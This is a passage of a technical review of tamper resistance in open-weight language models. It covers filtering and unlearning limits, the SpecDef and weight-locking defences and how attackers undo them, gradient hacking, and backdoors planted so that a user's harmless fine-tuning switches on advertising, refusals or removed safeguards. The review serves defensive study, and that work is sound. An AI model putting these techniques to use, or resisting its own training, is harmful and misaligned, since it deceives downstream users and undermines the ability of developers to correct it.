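All these results come from particular attacks, but a developer would prefer a general guarantee. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's lack of information about a subject does not by itself guarantee that the model will need many steps to learn it.

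They define information as mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another and is zero when the two are independent. They consider the mutual information between the weights and a harmful dataset, which complete filtering brings to zero. They also consider the mutual information between the model's internal representation and the correct answers, which unlearning is meant to bring to zero.

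Their counterexample has zero information in both senses. Let the input X be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer Y equal X. The model outputs aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0, so it reveals nothing about Y. An attacker now fine-tunes it with half the squared error as the loss. Because X² = 1, the loss for every example is

½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²

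The slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model answers every question correctly.

The developer could have produced this model by filtering. Suppose a second weight, v, handles a useful task, and the developer trains only v, on safe data. The harmful examples never affect either weight, so the weights contain no information about them. The attack changes only a and leaves the useful ability intact. If a minimum number of attack steps is guaranteed for every model with zero information about the harmful examples, it must hold for this model too, so that minimum cannot be more than one.

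The attack is fast because the input already contains the answer in a usable form, and the model only has to pass it on. A language model's reading ability and general knowledge of biology could speed up an attack in a similar way.

A model with zero information can also resist gradient descent completely, as a slightly larger example shows. Let the output be abX. With a = 0 and b = 1, one step of size 1 again solves the task. With both weights at 0, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, much as in Pope's network with its inactive last layer. The two releases therefore differ in their resistance to the attack even though they behave identically and contain the same information.

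More information does not always mean faster relearning, either. Rosati and colleagues consider a model with one weight that trains once on a harmful label, −1 or +1, and otherwise only on safe examples with label 0. Each safe step shrinks the weight towards 0 but preserves its sign, so the harmful label can always be recovered from the weight. If every training step covers half the distance to its target, a model trained on the harmful example last needs two more steps on that example to bring its loss there down to 0.01, while a model that took ten safe steps afterwards needs three.

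Different sets of weights can compute the same function but learn at different speeds. In the model abX, doubling a and halving b leaves every output unchanged but changes the gradients, and therefore the path of gradient descent. An attacker can make such a change before fine-tuning, so a guarantee that knowledge is hard to relearn has to hold for whichever equivalent set of weights learns fastest.

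Rosati and colleagues tried this on the Deep Ignorance models by rescaling two sets of weights in the attention layers, which leaves the models' outputs the same. They then fine-tuned on WMDP questions for 293 steps, with three random seeds:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
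| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They call the resistance of Deep Ignorance an artefact of how the weights represent the model, but this claim is stronger than their results support. The rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model on the training questions but remained six points behind on new ones, though three seeds are too few to be sure of that gap. By their own reasoning, the comparison should use the fastest-learning version of each model, but they did not report rescaling the unfiltered model to learn faster. The attack used plain gradient steps, and rescaling may have a different effect with the adaptive optimisers that most people use.

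The proof does not depend on this experiment. Rosati and colleagues do not conclude that filtering is useless, since it can raise an attacker's starting loss or leave the model with fewer useful features. A guarantee would require showing that these changes slow every attack it covers.

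## What optimisation theory says about blocking fine-tuning

The curvature of the loss might guarantee that relearning is slow, because it limits how large a training step can be. Missing knowledge does not guarantee this. In the paper that contains the learning-rate sweep, Rosati and colleagues built a defence based on curvature and then proved a limit on defences of this kind.

### Curvature and the size of a step

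A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts depending on their direction. Its singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The Hessian is the matrix that converts a small movement of the weights into the resulting change in the slope of the loss, so its largest singular value is the strongest curvature at that point. The smoothness constant L is an upper limit on the curvature throughout the region where training takes place, so moving the weights a distance d changes the slope by at most Ld.

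Take a loss with two weights:

J = ½(x² + 100y²)

The curvature is 1 along x and 100 along y, so L is 100. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 100η. If η is above 0.02, each step overshoots y = 0 and leaves y farther from zero than before. A safe choice is 1/L, or 0.01. This brings y to zero in one step, but x shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and takes 459 steps to shrink a hundredfold. If the curvature along y were 10,000, the safe learning rate would be 0.0001 and x would need about 46,000 steps.

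A change of units removes the difficulty. If z = 10y, the loss becomes ½(x² + z²). The curvature is then 1 in both directions, and one step of size 1 reaches the minimum. An attacker can make such a change too. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, does something similar automatically by dividing each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent slopes.

### Why the defence targets curvature

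Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result. With steps of size 1/L, gradient descent finds a point where the slope is below ε within

(LR/ε)²

steps, where R is the distance from the starting weights to a point where the slope is zero. They consider three ways to slow an attacker down:

- **Bad minima.** The defender could start the model near a point with a high loss that gradient descent cannot leave, as in Pope's toy network. In deep networks such points seem to be rare, finding them is computationally intractable, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the steps.
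- **Distance.** The defender could increase R. But pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and Rosati and colleagues report that pushing them away with gradient ascent has not worked. DETER, which applies gradient ascent during pretraining, had more success than this suggests.
- **Curvature.** The defender could increase L, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

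They choose curvature. They also reject making the loss flatter, since the attacker could then take larger steps.

### From one layer to the whole Hessian

The Hessian of a large model is far too big to compute, so Rosati and colleagues look for a lower bound on its largest singular value. A matrix always has a largest singular value at least as big as that of any block cut out of it. Some blocks of the Hessian describe how two layers affect each other's slopes, and these blocks contain the weight matrix of a layer in between. If such a block is a product ABC, with B the weight matrix, then

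σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σᵣ(A) · σ₁(B) · σₛ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, and σᵣ and σₛ are its r-th and s-th largest, with r and s chosen to give the strongest bound. The cosines measure how closely the directions one matrix stretches align with those of the next. If a cosine is zero, the bound is useless. Otherwise, with A, C and the angles fixed, multiplying σ₁(B) by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 1,000.

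A chain of three weights shows why this happens. If the output is w₃w₂w₁, its second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂, so a larger middle weight makes the slope for each outer weight change faster as the other outer weight changes. In a tiny network, raising one layer's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the Hessian's largest singular value from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

Strictly, the bound applies to the curvature of the model's output. Rosati and colleagues extend it to the loss by assuming that the model is still far from fitting the attacker's data. As the model gets closer to fitting the data, another term in the Hessian can dominate and partly offset the effect.

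### SpecDef

Their defence, SpecDef (short for "spectral deformation"), has three steps:

1. Pick a few layers and break each weight matrix down into its singular values and directions.
2. Multiply the largest singular values by a number α. Most of the language-model experiments changed 25 singular values in each of five layers.
3. Next to each changed layer, insert an extra layer that divides by α along the same directions.

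For example, if we add a weight c to the chain and set every weight to 1, the output w₃cw₂w₁ is 1. SpecDef with α = 1,000 changes w₂ to 1,000 and c to 0.001, which leaves the output at 1. But adding 0.001 to c now doubles the output, whereas before the change it would have raised the output by only 0.1 per cent. A learning rate that suited the original model can therefore ruin the new one.

The procedure took less than 15 seconds on gpt-oss-20b. Scores on four benchmarks of ordinary ability changed by at most one point, even with α at a billion.

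Rosati and colleagues first tested SpecDef on a Llama model with eight billion weights, after ELM had removed its biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought accuracy back above 60 per cent within 20 to 120 steps. With α = 10,000, every run collapsed at all five learning rates, usually within 10 steps. They define collapse as a doubling of perplexity on ordinary text, and count it as a success for the defence because an attacker wants a working model.

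Harmful fine-tuning was harder to block. At the lowest learning rate, the unmodified model took 293 steps to give harmful answers 60 per cent of the time. With α between 1,000 and 10,000, some runs collapsed, but others reached 60 per cent within a few dozen steps. The moderate multiplier made these successful attacks faster because it steepened the slopes without making training unstable. Only an α of one million made every run collapse at every learning rate.

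On gpt-oss-20b, where the attacker trained low-rank adapters, the unmodified model took 193 to 580 steps to reach the same target. Some attacks still succeeded with α = 1,000, but all attacks collapsed by the tenth step with α = 10,000.

The team also tried three optimisers that adjust for curvature. All runs with Sophia collapsed at α = 1,000, all runs with AdaHessian at 10,000, and all runs with Muon at 100,000. With α = 1,000, Muon reached the target in an average of 140 steps at its highest learning rate, compared with 316 on the unmodified model. These optimisers do not remove the problem because they still need small steps when the curvature changes quickly, and SpecDef often increases that rate too.

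Most of these experiments show that the modified model breaks at learning rates suited to the original, but not that it trains slowly at a rate suited to it. The learning-rate sweeps on language models went no lower than the lowest rate at which the original could learn within 510 steps, and a model with steeper slopes may learn at lower rates.

An experiment on the image generator Stable Diffusion suggests this matters. The attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's style to a version of the model from which other researchers had removed it. SpecDef with α = 10,000 blocked the main attack, but at a hundredth of the main attack's learning rate, the attacker recovered the style about as well as on an unprotected model. With α = 100,000, the defence failed only at a thousandth of the original rate, and with α = 1 billion it held at every rate tested.

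Rosati and colleagues suggest setting α to at least the reciprocal of the smallest learning rate that still has an effect. Below some rate, rounding erases the updates, though an attacker could lower that limit by computing with more digits.

SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, so it suits only a publisher who wants nobody to fine-tune the model. For such a publisher, it may prevent accidental damage.

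### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

Rosati and colleagues' proofs do not establish their claim that SpecDef provably slows training. They present the bound (LR/ε)² as a minimum number of steps. However, they derive it by calculating how small the slope must become after a given number of steps, which shows only that this many steps are enough.

The loss J = 50x² has a curvature of 100. Gradient descent from x = 1 with a step size of 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step, whereas the bound for ε = 0.01 is 100 million steps. If the curvature rises to 10,000, the bound rises to a trillion steps, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.0001 still reaches the minimum in one step.

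They also give a bound for Nesterov's method, which uses momentum to speed up gradient descent:

√(2LR²/ε) − 1

Here ε is the remaining excess loss, and the bound applies to convex (bowl-shaped) losses. Like the previous bound, it gives a number of steps that is sufficient. No method based only on slopes can guarantee a better rate for every convex loss with the same L, so some losses are this hard, but the loss of a SpecDef model is not necessarily one of them.

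The proof that SpecDef increases curvature also needs correcting. It uses the second derivative with respect to the layers on either side of the changed pair, and α and 1/α cancel in that derivative. In the chain, it is cw₂, which equals 1 before and after the change. The second derivative with respect to c and w₁ is w₃w₂, which does rise from 1 to 1,000, and the team's numerical tests measure the equivalent of this derivative.

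So the theory supports the narrower claim that SpecDef preserves the model's outputs and can make its curvature large enough to force plain gradient descent to take smaller steps. The smaller steps slow training if the attacker's task depends on directions that remain flat, like x in the two-weight example. Whether a language model's task depends on such directions has to be tested experimentally.

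### What an attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about SpecDef can multiply each inserted layer back into its neighbour, which restores the original matrix with almost no computation. They also prove two theorems about raising curvature in general, because a more careful defender might disguise the change.

The first theorem shows that a defence that can raise the curvature without limit while preserving the outputs must work through the weight matrices. It assumes a feed-forward network with bounded inputs and activation functions that do not amplify differences and have bounded first and second derivatives. The proof breaks the Hessian down into products of inputs, activation derivatives and weight matrices. The inputs and derivatives are bounded, so only the weights can make these products arbitrarily large. Rosati and colleagues argue that the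 result extends to common architectures, including transformers, under mild further assumptions.

The second theorem gives the cost of undoing the change. Suppose that a network has n layers and that the largest singular value of any weight matrix is M. By adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, an attacker can lower the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

without changing the outputs. The proof replaces each matrix with k matrices whose product equals the original, and gives each of them the k-th root of its singular values. For example, three successive stretches by 100 can replace one stretch by a million.

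This favours the attacker. To bring the largest singular value down to r, the attacker needs

k = log M / log r

If M is a million and r is 10, k is 6. If the defender squares M to a trillion, k only doubles to 12, because (M²)^(1/(2k)) = M^(1/k). So as the defender increases M, the attacker's model grows only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

However, the theorem limits the singular values of individual matrices, not the curvature. In the chain, replacing w₂ = 1,000 with two weights of about 31.6 leaves the slope for c as steep as before, because c still multiplies their product. The evidence that splitting layers restores training is experimental.

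In a Llama model with one changed layer, one added layer was enough to restore training for α = 100,000, two for a million and three for a billion. The team also applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million weights, which more than doubled its size. To undo this, the attacker had to enlarge the modified model about 4 times for α = 100,000 and 6 times for a million. For ten million, the reported figure is 10 times, but the reported parameter count of 4.99 billion implies just under 6. The time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The attacker needed more added layers when splitting every layer than in the single-layer test because even moderate singular values multiply across a network.

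### Defences outside the theorems

Rosati and colleagues at one point extend their conclusion to any method that tries to maximise an attacker's training time, but their own measurements do not support this. TAR, RepNoise and the unlearning methods they examined left the singular values of the weight matrices close to those of the original model, so these defences do not raise curvature in this way. They accept in an appendix that the theory does not rule out these defences as a class. The theorems also do not cover data filtering, or defences based on bad minima or distance.

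The appendix suggests that earlier defences instead make the loss flat in the directions needed for the harmful task, so an attacker with an ordinary learning rate makes little progress. To test this, the team multiplied the largest singular values in 20 layers of each defended model by 10. RepNoise, which had kept accuracy below the target for 510 steps, now failed after about 26. The result for TAR was less clear, because some runs collapsed. A mild version of SpecDef can thus be used to attack other defences.

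### Making each training step more expensive

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, try to make each fine-tuning step use more resources. They argue that a defender who searches for high curvature by gradient descent faces the same obstacles as the attacker. In a small test on handwritten digits, they rewarded a network for high curvature and penalised changes to its outputs. No run achieved high curvature while keeping the outputs nearly unchanged. Rescaling two layers by hand achieves high curvature and keeps the outputs exactly the same, but an attacker can reverse it.

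Their method uses a difference between running and training a model. A model that only produces answers can discard its intermediate results as it goes. Training has to keep them, or compute them again, in order to work out the slopes. The defender therefore replaces each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes every token separately, with a long stack of thin layers:

h ← h + a·U·φ(V·norm(h))

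Here h is the list of d numbers that represents the token. V compresses it to r numbers, φ is a nonlinear function, U expands the result back to d numbers, and a is a trained scaling factor. "Norm" rescales h. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, d is 1,024, r is 32, and each stack has 141 thin layers. Each stack has about as many weights as the original block.

The defender first trains each stack to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the stacks together so that the whole model's predictions match the original's.

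Each thin layer adds about 3d + 2r stored numbers per token during training, so a stack of 141 layers adds around 440,000. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that fine-tuning the locked model takes at least c × d/r times as long as fine-tuning the original, where c is a constant and d/r is 32 for this model. But the proof assumes that the attacker stores every intermediate result, that those from the feed-forward blocks take up most of the memory, that training speed is proportional to the number of examples that fit in memory, and that the locked model needs as many training tokens as the original.

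Gradient checkpointing, a common technique, removes most of this barrier by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest. Recomputing them once increases the arithmetic by only a third, so d/r is not a bound on the resources a competent attacker would need.

When fine-tuned on encyclopedia text with checkpointing, the locked Qwen3-0.6B needed 4.8 times as many tokens and 6.4 times as much arithmetic as the original to reach the same loss. The locked model with 1.7 billion weights needed 10 times as many tokens and 13.3 times as much arithmetic. Training took 109 times as long for the smaller model and 189 times as long for the larger one, but Sakamoto and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because the software was unoptimised. Neither locked model matched its original's best loss during the test.

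They also pretrained and locked models of their own. The table shows how many times as many tokens the locked models needed to reach the same loss. For sentiment labels, it compares the steps needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy.

| Fine-tuning data | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia text | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Instructions | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Harmful answers | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
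| Mathematics | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Computer code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sentiment labels | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

For harmful answers, the extra training was smaller for larger models. For sentiment labels, there was hardly any, probably because the model already represented the difference between positive and negative sentences. The time per step still increased on every task.

The depth of the stacks does not explain the extra tokens. A version with a single wide layer in place of each stack resisted fine-tuning on encyclopedia text as strongly as one with 142 thin layers. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the resistance to the difference in structure between the new blocks and the ones they replace. Incomplete imitation of the original blocks might also contribute, and a control model with newly trained blocks of the original design would help separate the two explanations. Depth does increase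 memory use and the time per step.

Locking also damaged some abilities. The eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 73.0 to 58.1 per cent. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this drop to a short imitation phase and to text that differed from Qwen's original pretraining data. Their own models lost little on most tests, but scored near chance on MMLU even before locking, so it is unclear from those models whether better-matched data solves the problem. The locked Qwen3 model also took longer to read prompts, by 22 per cent for long ones and 135 per cent for short ones in the deepest version tested.

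Neither theorem applies to weight locking. It does not depend on large singular values, so splitting the layers further would only slow training. The nonlinear functions between the thin layers also prevent an attacker from multiplying those layers together.

But an attacker can reverse the defender's procedure by training ordinary blocks to imitate the stacks. For the 0.6-billion-weight model, recovering most of the quality took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for locking the model. Recovery takes about 50 times as much computation as one ordinary fine-tune, so an attacker has little reason to do it for a single task, but more reason if they want to fine-tune the model repeatedly or share an unlocked copy.

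An H100 graphics card running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would do that much arithmetic in about five hours, not counting the time to run the locked model as a teacher. The recovered model was still improving at that point, so full recovery would take more computation. Recovery was also less efficient without the text used for locking.

### Can part of a network protect itself?

In *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge argues more generally that networks can't easily resist training. A gradient hacker is a hypothetical part of a network that steers training to preserve its own behaviour. Millidge argues that ordinary gradient descent gives it almost no way to do this.

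Gradient descent computes a slope for every weight at the same time. If a component makes the loss worse, training changes the component itself, the connections into and out of it, and the parts of the network that respond to it, all in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This happens even if keeping the component would lower the loss later, because gradient descent does not account for later loss. Making the loss jump when the component is changed would not prevent the change either, because the slope measures only the effect of an infinitely small movement.

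Millidge lists several exceptions:

- Developers often limit the size of each update, so a component with enormous weights could take many steps to change.
- Each update averages over a batch of examples, and effects on different examples could cancel out.
- A component could survive for a long time where the curvature is very unfavourable, for instance in a flat region.
- Some architectures block slopes at certain points, which shields whatever lies behind them.
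- In reinforcement learning, the model's output affects the data it trains on next.

Developers can look for most of these by inspecting the architecture, the updates or the curvature, but cancellation within a batch is hard to detect. Better optimisers also reduce the protection that poor curvature gives.

The argument is weaker than a theorem because it rests on informal reasoning and on Millidge's failed attempts to build toy examples by hand. It also applies only to components that increase the loss, so it counts against blocking but not against steering or persistence. Those rely on quantities that the data do not determine, such as w₁ − w₂ in the two-weight model.

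Real training uses finite steps, which give a defender more ways to control what fine-tuning does than infinitely small steps would. SpecDef makes a finite step overshoot, and Finn and Levine's construction makes a step of a known size produce any chosen behaviour. An attacker can respond to either by changing the step size.

Batch noise may account for some of the filtered Deep Ignorance model's resistance. Rosati and colleagues reached the attack's 60 per cent target in around 200 steps by averaging each update over more examples, at a learning rate where the attack had missed that target in the sweep. Each step used far more data, however, so the attack did not necessarily take less compute.

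### The cost of starting again

An attacker does not have to fine-tune the published weights at all. They can pretrain a new model, or train an unprotected one to imitate the published model's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation needs only the outputs, so neither high curvature nor an awkward architecture can prevent it. If C stands for cost, the cheapest successful attack costs at most

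min(C_pretraining, C_distillation) + C_ordinary fine-tuning

The last term is the compute needed to teach the forbidden ability to a model with no lock. Both papers on making training harder exclude attackers who have enough compute to distil or retrain. Sakamoto and colleagues put the compute for distilling and retraining at the same order of magnitude for a model of comparable quality, and their method for reversing the lock takes less than either.

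If the published model lacks some knowledge, a distilled copy will lack it too, so the attacker still has to find data and train the copy on it. Locking the weights adds to that work only until someone makes and shares an unlocked copy.

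## Hidden behaviours that fine-tuning switches on

Suppose a company downloads a small open-weight model, runs the usual safety tests and finds nothing wrong. It then fine-tunes the model on mathematics problems that contain no advertising, and the model starts mentioning McDonald's in more than a quarter of its answers to general questions. The publisher had planted this behaviour in the original weights, and the company's fine-tuning switched it on.

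In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models with hidden behaviours that fine-tuning switches on. The model's publisher does nothing after release and does not need to know who will fine-tune the model or on what data.

### Backdoors that merely survive fine-tuning

An ordinary backdoor, like those in Anthropic's Sleeper Agents paper, works before fine-tuning, but someone has to supply its trigger, usually a phrase in the prompt. In 2020 Kurita, Michel and Neubig described weight poisoning, which alters a pretrained model so that such a backdoor survives the user's fine-tuning.

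Fine-tuning often weakens these backdoors. Cui, Han and colleagues found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) that typical backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. Their own backdoor kept more than 99 per cent, because training on the clean task pushed the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on news classification. The model classified news almost as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean model (91.55 against 91.68 per cent), so a user could not have detected the backdoor from its accuracy on that task.

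A careful tester who knew the trigger could find any of these backdoors in the published model, but not a backdoor that stays inactive until fine-tuning. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, had already built image classifiers with backdoors that don't respond even to the correct trigger until harmless fine-tuning activates them.

### Same answers, different weights

Two models with identical outputs can learn differently, as with the model abX, and a malicious publisher can exploit this. Take a model with three weights that answers an input (x₁, x₂) with

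wx₁ + uvx₂

An honest publisher releases the model with all three weights at 0, while a malicious publisher sets v = 3 and leaves w and u at 0. Both versions output 0 for every input, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

A user trains each version on the input (1,1) with target 2, using half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. In the honest version, the slopes for u and v are zero, so only w moves, and it settles at 2. In the malicious version, the slope for u is three times the slope for w, so the first step moves w to 0.2 and u to 0.6. The output is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2, which fits the example exactly, so training stops. On the input (0,1), which the user never trained on, the honest version outputs 0 and the malicious version outputs 1.8.

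A large network offers far more room for this, and Gloaguen and colleagues search it with the two loops of meta-training. In outline, they minimise

L_normal(θ) + λ E[ L_planted(θ′) ]

L_normal measures how far the published model's answers differ from a clean model's. L_planted is low when a copy shows the chosen behaviour after a simulated fine-tune. Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models use nearly the same objective for defence.

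### Results on small models

The table shows how often two attacked models mentioned McDonald's in answers to 1,500 general questions. Llama-3.2-1B has about one billion weights and Phi-2 just under three billion.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Code | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

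Clean versions of both models advertised at most 0.1 per cent of the time after the same fine-tuning, so the advertising did not come from the data.

Fine-tuning on the general instructions barely activated the advertising. These instructions are ordinary questions with ordinary answers, so every example teaches the model to answer without advertising. Mathematics problems don't teach the model whether to advertise when it answers ordinary questions. In a separate test, the attack was weakest whenever the user's data matched the data in the attacker's simulation, and such a match may have contributed to the weak result here.

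An attempt to plant needless refusals was also limited because the planted behaviour conflicted with the user's data. Most fine-tuning data teach a model to answer. The refusal rate passed 10 per cent only after fine-tuning on mathematics, where it reached 25.2 per cent for Llama and 21.7 per cent for Phi-2. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also lists this conflict as one of the attack's limits.

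Removing safeguards worked much better. Before fine-tuning, an attacked Llama model with three billion weights complied with 3.1 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 4.4 per cent for the original model. After fine-tuning on the four harmless datasets, the attacked model complied with between 55.5 and 94.7 per cent. The original also became less safe after fine-tuning, as chat models often do, but it complied with only 11.0 to 42.7 per cent.

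The attack weakened some of the models' ordinary abilities. Phi-2 with planted advertising fell from 76.3 to 66.5 per cent on a science exam and from 56.7 to 51.3 per cent on school mathematics. The three-billion-weight model with removable safeguards fell from 56.7 to 42.7 per cent on programming, though it improved on the science exam. Gloaguen and colleagues regard the overall loss as small. A user would notice it only by comparing the scores with those of the clean model.

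### How much the user's settings matter

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to the user's choices, but their figures for planted advertising in the smaller Llama model support a more limited claim. Each is an average over five runs, and each row changes one setting:

| User's settings | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
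| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Low-rank adapter | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Adafactor optimiser | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Longer training weakened the behaviour but did not remove it. Using an adapter, a different optimiser or a different learning rate kept it below 10 per cent of answers on every dataset. However, the standard settings are close to the defaults of a widely used training library, so users who keep those defaults are most at risk. The behaviour also appeared in 12.0 per cent of answers after preference training, which the attacker had not simulated.

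### Why the attacker has the easier task

These failures would make a safeguard inadequate, since a few successful attacks were enough to defeat TAR, but an attacker who plants a behaviour can tolerate them. Suppose a planted behaviour emerges in one fine-tune in ten, independently each time. If 20 people fine-tune the model, the chance that at least one of them gets the behaviour is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If a safeguard holds in nine fine-tunes out of ten, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has the same 88 per cent chance of breaking it at least once.

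The malicious publisher can also pick a behaviour that most users' data don't cover, and honest users have no reason to look for fine-tuning settings that avoid it.

### Larger models

Limited computing power restricted Gloaguen and colleagues to models of up to three billion weights. The closest evidence on larger models is *All-in-One* (2026), in which Zhan, Egashira and colleagues attacked models with roughly four to eight billion weights. The behaviours they hid appear when a user compresses the model or merges it with another. Quantisation, for example, compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A Llama model with eight billion weights mentioned McDonald's in 1 per cent of its answers as published and in 97 per cent after one common kind of 4-bit quantisation.

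The attack was not designed for fine-tuning, but in a preliminary experiment on the eight-billion-weight model, harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text also activated it. Fine-tuning on code had no lasting effect. This is thin evidence even for models of that size, and weaker still for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

### Checking where a model comes from

A user can download the weights from the original developer and compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match rules out tampering by anyone in between, but not by the developer. Reasoning supports this check, but none of these experiments tests it.

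Even when a model performs well, users need to know where it came from. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model that beat its clean counterpart by six points on a benchmark in Galician, a language that most models handle poorly. That gave Galician users a good reason to download it. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the model mentioned McDonald's in 92.3 per cent of its answers.

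### Testing again after fine-tuning

Gloaguen and colleagues mainly recommend running safety tests on the fine-tuned model as well as the published one. The planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run can be enough to reveal it.

But the tests have to cover the right behaviour. At the 3.6 per cent rate in the adapter row above, a sample of 100 answers would have a 97 per cent chance of mentioning McDonald's at least once, but few safety tests count mentions of restaurants. The attack can also be combined with a trigger. In one version, fine-tuning on code produced a model that advertised in 68.1 per cent of answers when the prompt contained a keyword and in 0.1 per cent otherwise. Before fine-tuning, the keyword had no effect. A user who repeated every test after fine-tuning would still miss this behaviour unless a prompt happened to contain the keyword.

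### Comparing with a trusted model

Fine-tuning a trusted model on the same data as the suspect model, then asking both the same questions, helps a user separate planted behaviour from the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. After training on code, the clean three-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 42.7 per cent of harmful requests and the attacked one with 89.9 per cent. A user who tested only the attacked model might attribute its result to the code training.

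For the one-billion-weight model, each fine-tune took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. The comparison can also reveal unexpected differences, such as the model favouring one restaurant. But Gloaguen and colleagues used clean models as experimental controls and did not test the comparison as a way of detecting attacks, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The comparison also misses behaviours that appear only in response to a keyword.

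### Disturbing the weights on purpose

Quantising a model or adding random noise to its weights can also reveal a hidden behaviour, and both take less compute than fine-tuning. When Gloaguen and colleagues quantised the attacked one-billion-weight model to 4 bits, the share of answers containing advertising rose from 0.3 to 91.8 per cent. With 8 bits, which changes the weights less, it was 0.4 per cent. A small amount of noise left the share at 0.6 per cent, and a larger amount raised it to 99.1 per cent.

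The model apparently behaves normally only when its weights stay close to the published ones. Zhan and colleagues' attack showed the same sensitivity to weight changes, and five of the six compression methods they had not targeted also strongly activated its hidden behaviour.

These are the only checks that Gloaguen and colleagues tested directly as early warnings, and they tested them on just one small model with a planted advertising behaviour. An attacker who expects these checks might train the model to behave normally under noise or quantisation, so a model that passes may still be unsafe. Noise can also damage a clean model's safeguards, so it is again useful to compare the results with those from a trusted model treated in the same way.

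### Inspecting weight changes

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that weight changes can reveal a trigger phrase without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Clean fine-tunes of the same model affect many of the same tokens, so the method looks for a token that stands out compared with several clean fine-tunes.

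In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, the method's top candidate among about 50,000 tokens was part of the real trigger. The models all had fewer than half a billion weights. Two kinds of attacker who knew the method reduced its success to zero, and one did so without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also cites another weight-based detector that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with seven billion (guessing would score 0.5).

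Khilar tested only backdoors with trigger phrases. The basic attack by Gloaguen and colleagues has no phrase to find, and nobody has tried the method on the version with a keyword. A user would also need the clean model the publisher started from, because comparing the weights before and after the user's own fine-tuning would mostly show changes caused by harmless data.

### Trying to remove the behaviour

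Evidence on removing these backdoors comes from image models. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that clean fine-tuning activates, then tested seven existing defences. Two general detectors flagged none of five models before fine-tuning. They flagged only one afterwards, and the detector that flagged it identified the wrong class. A detector built for CLIP, a family of models that link images with text, flagged all five attacked CLIP models and repaired them with little loss of accuracy.

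General repairs did not last. After fine-tuning, the backdoor worked on 87 per cent of test images. Removing neurons that seemed inactive on clean images cut this to 20 per cent but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 93 to 62 per cent. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the backdoor's success rate to 48 per cent. A user who finds a planted behaviour should start again with a different model unless the repair has been shown to survive further training.

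## How to test whether the shaping holds

To find out whether shaping survives fine-tuning, a developer has to fine-tune the model and look at the result. One run proves little, because a different learning rate or random seed can reverse the outcome, as the re-evaluations of TAR showed. A careful test has seven steps:

1. State what should hold, after which fine-tunes, and who may run them.
2. Set a budget in training steps, tokens and money.
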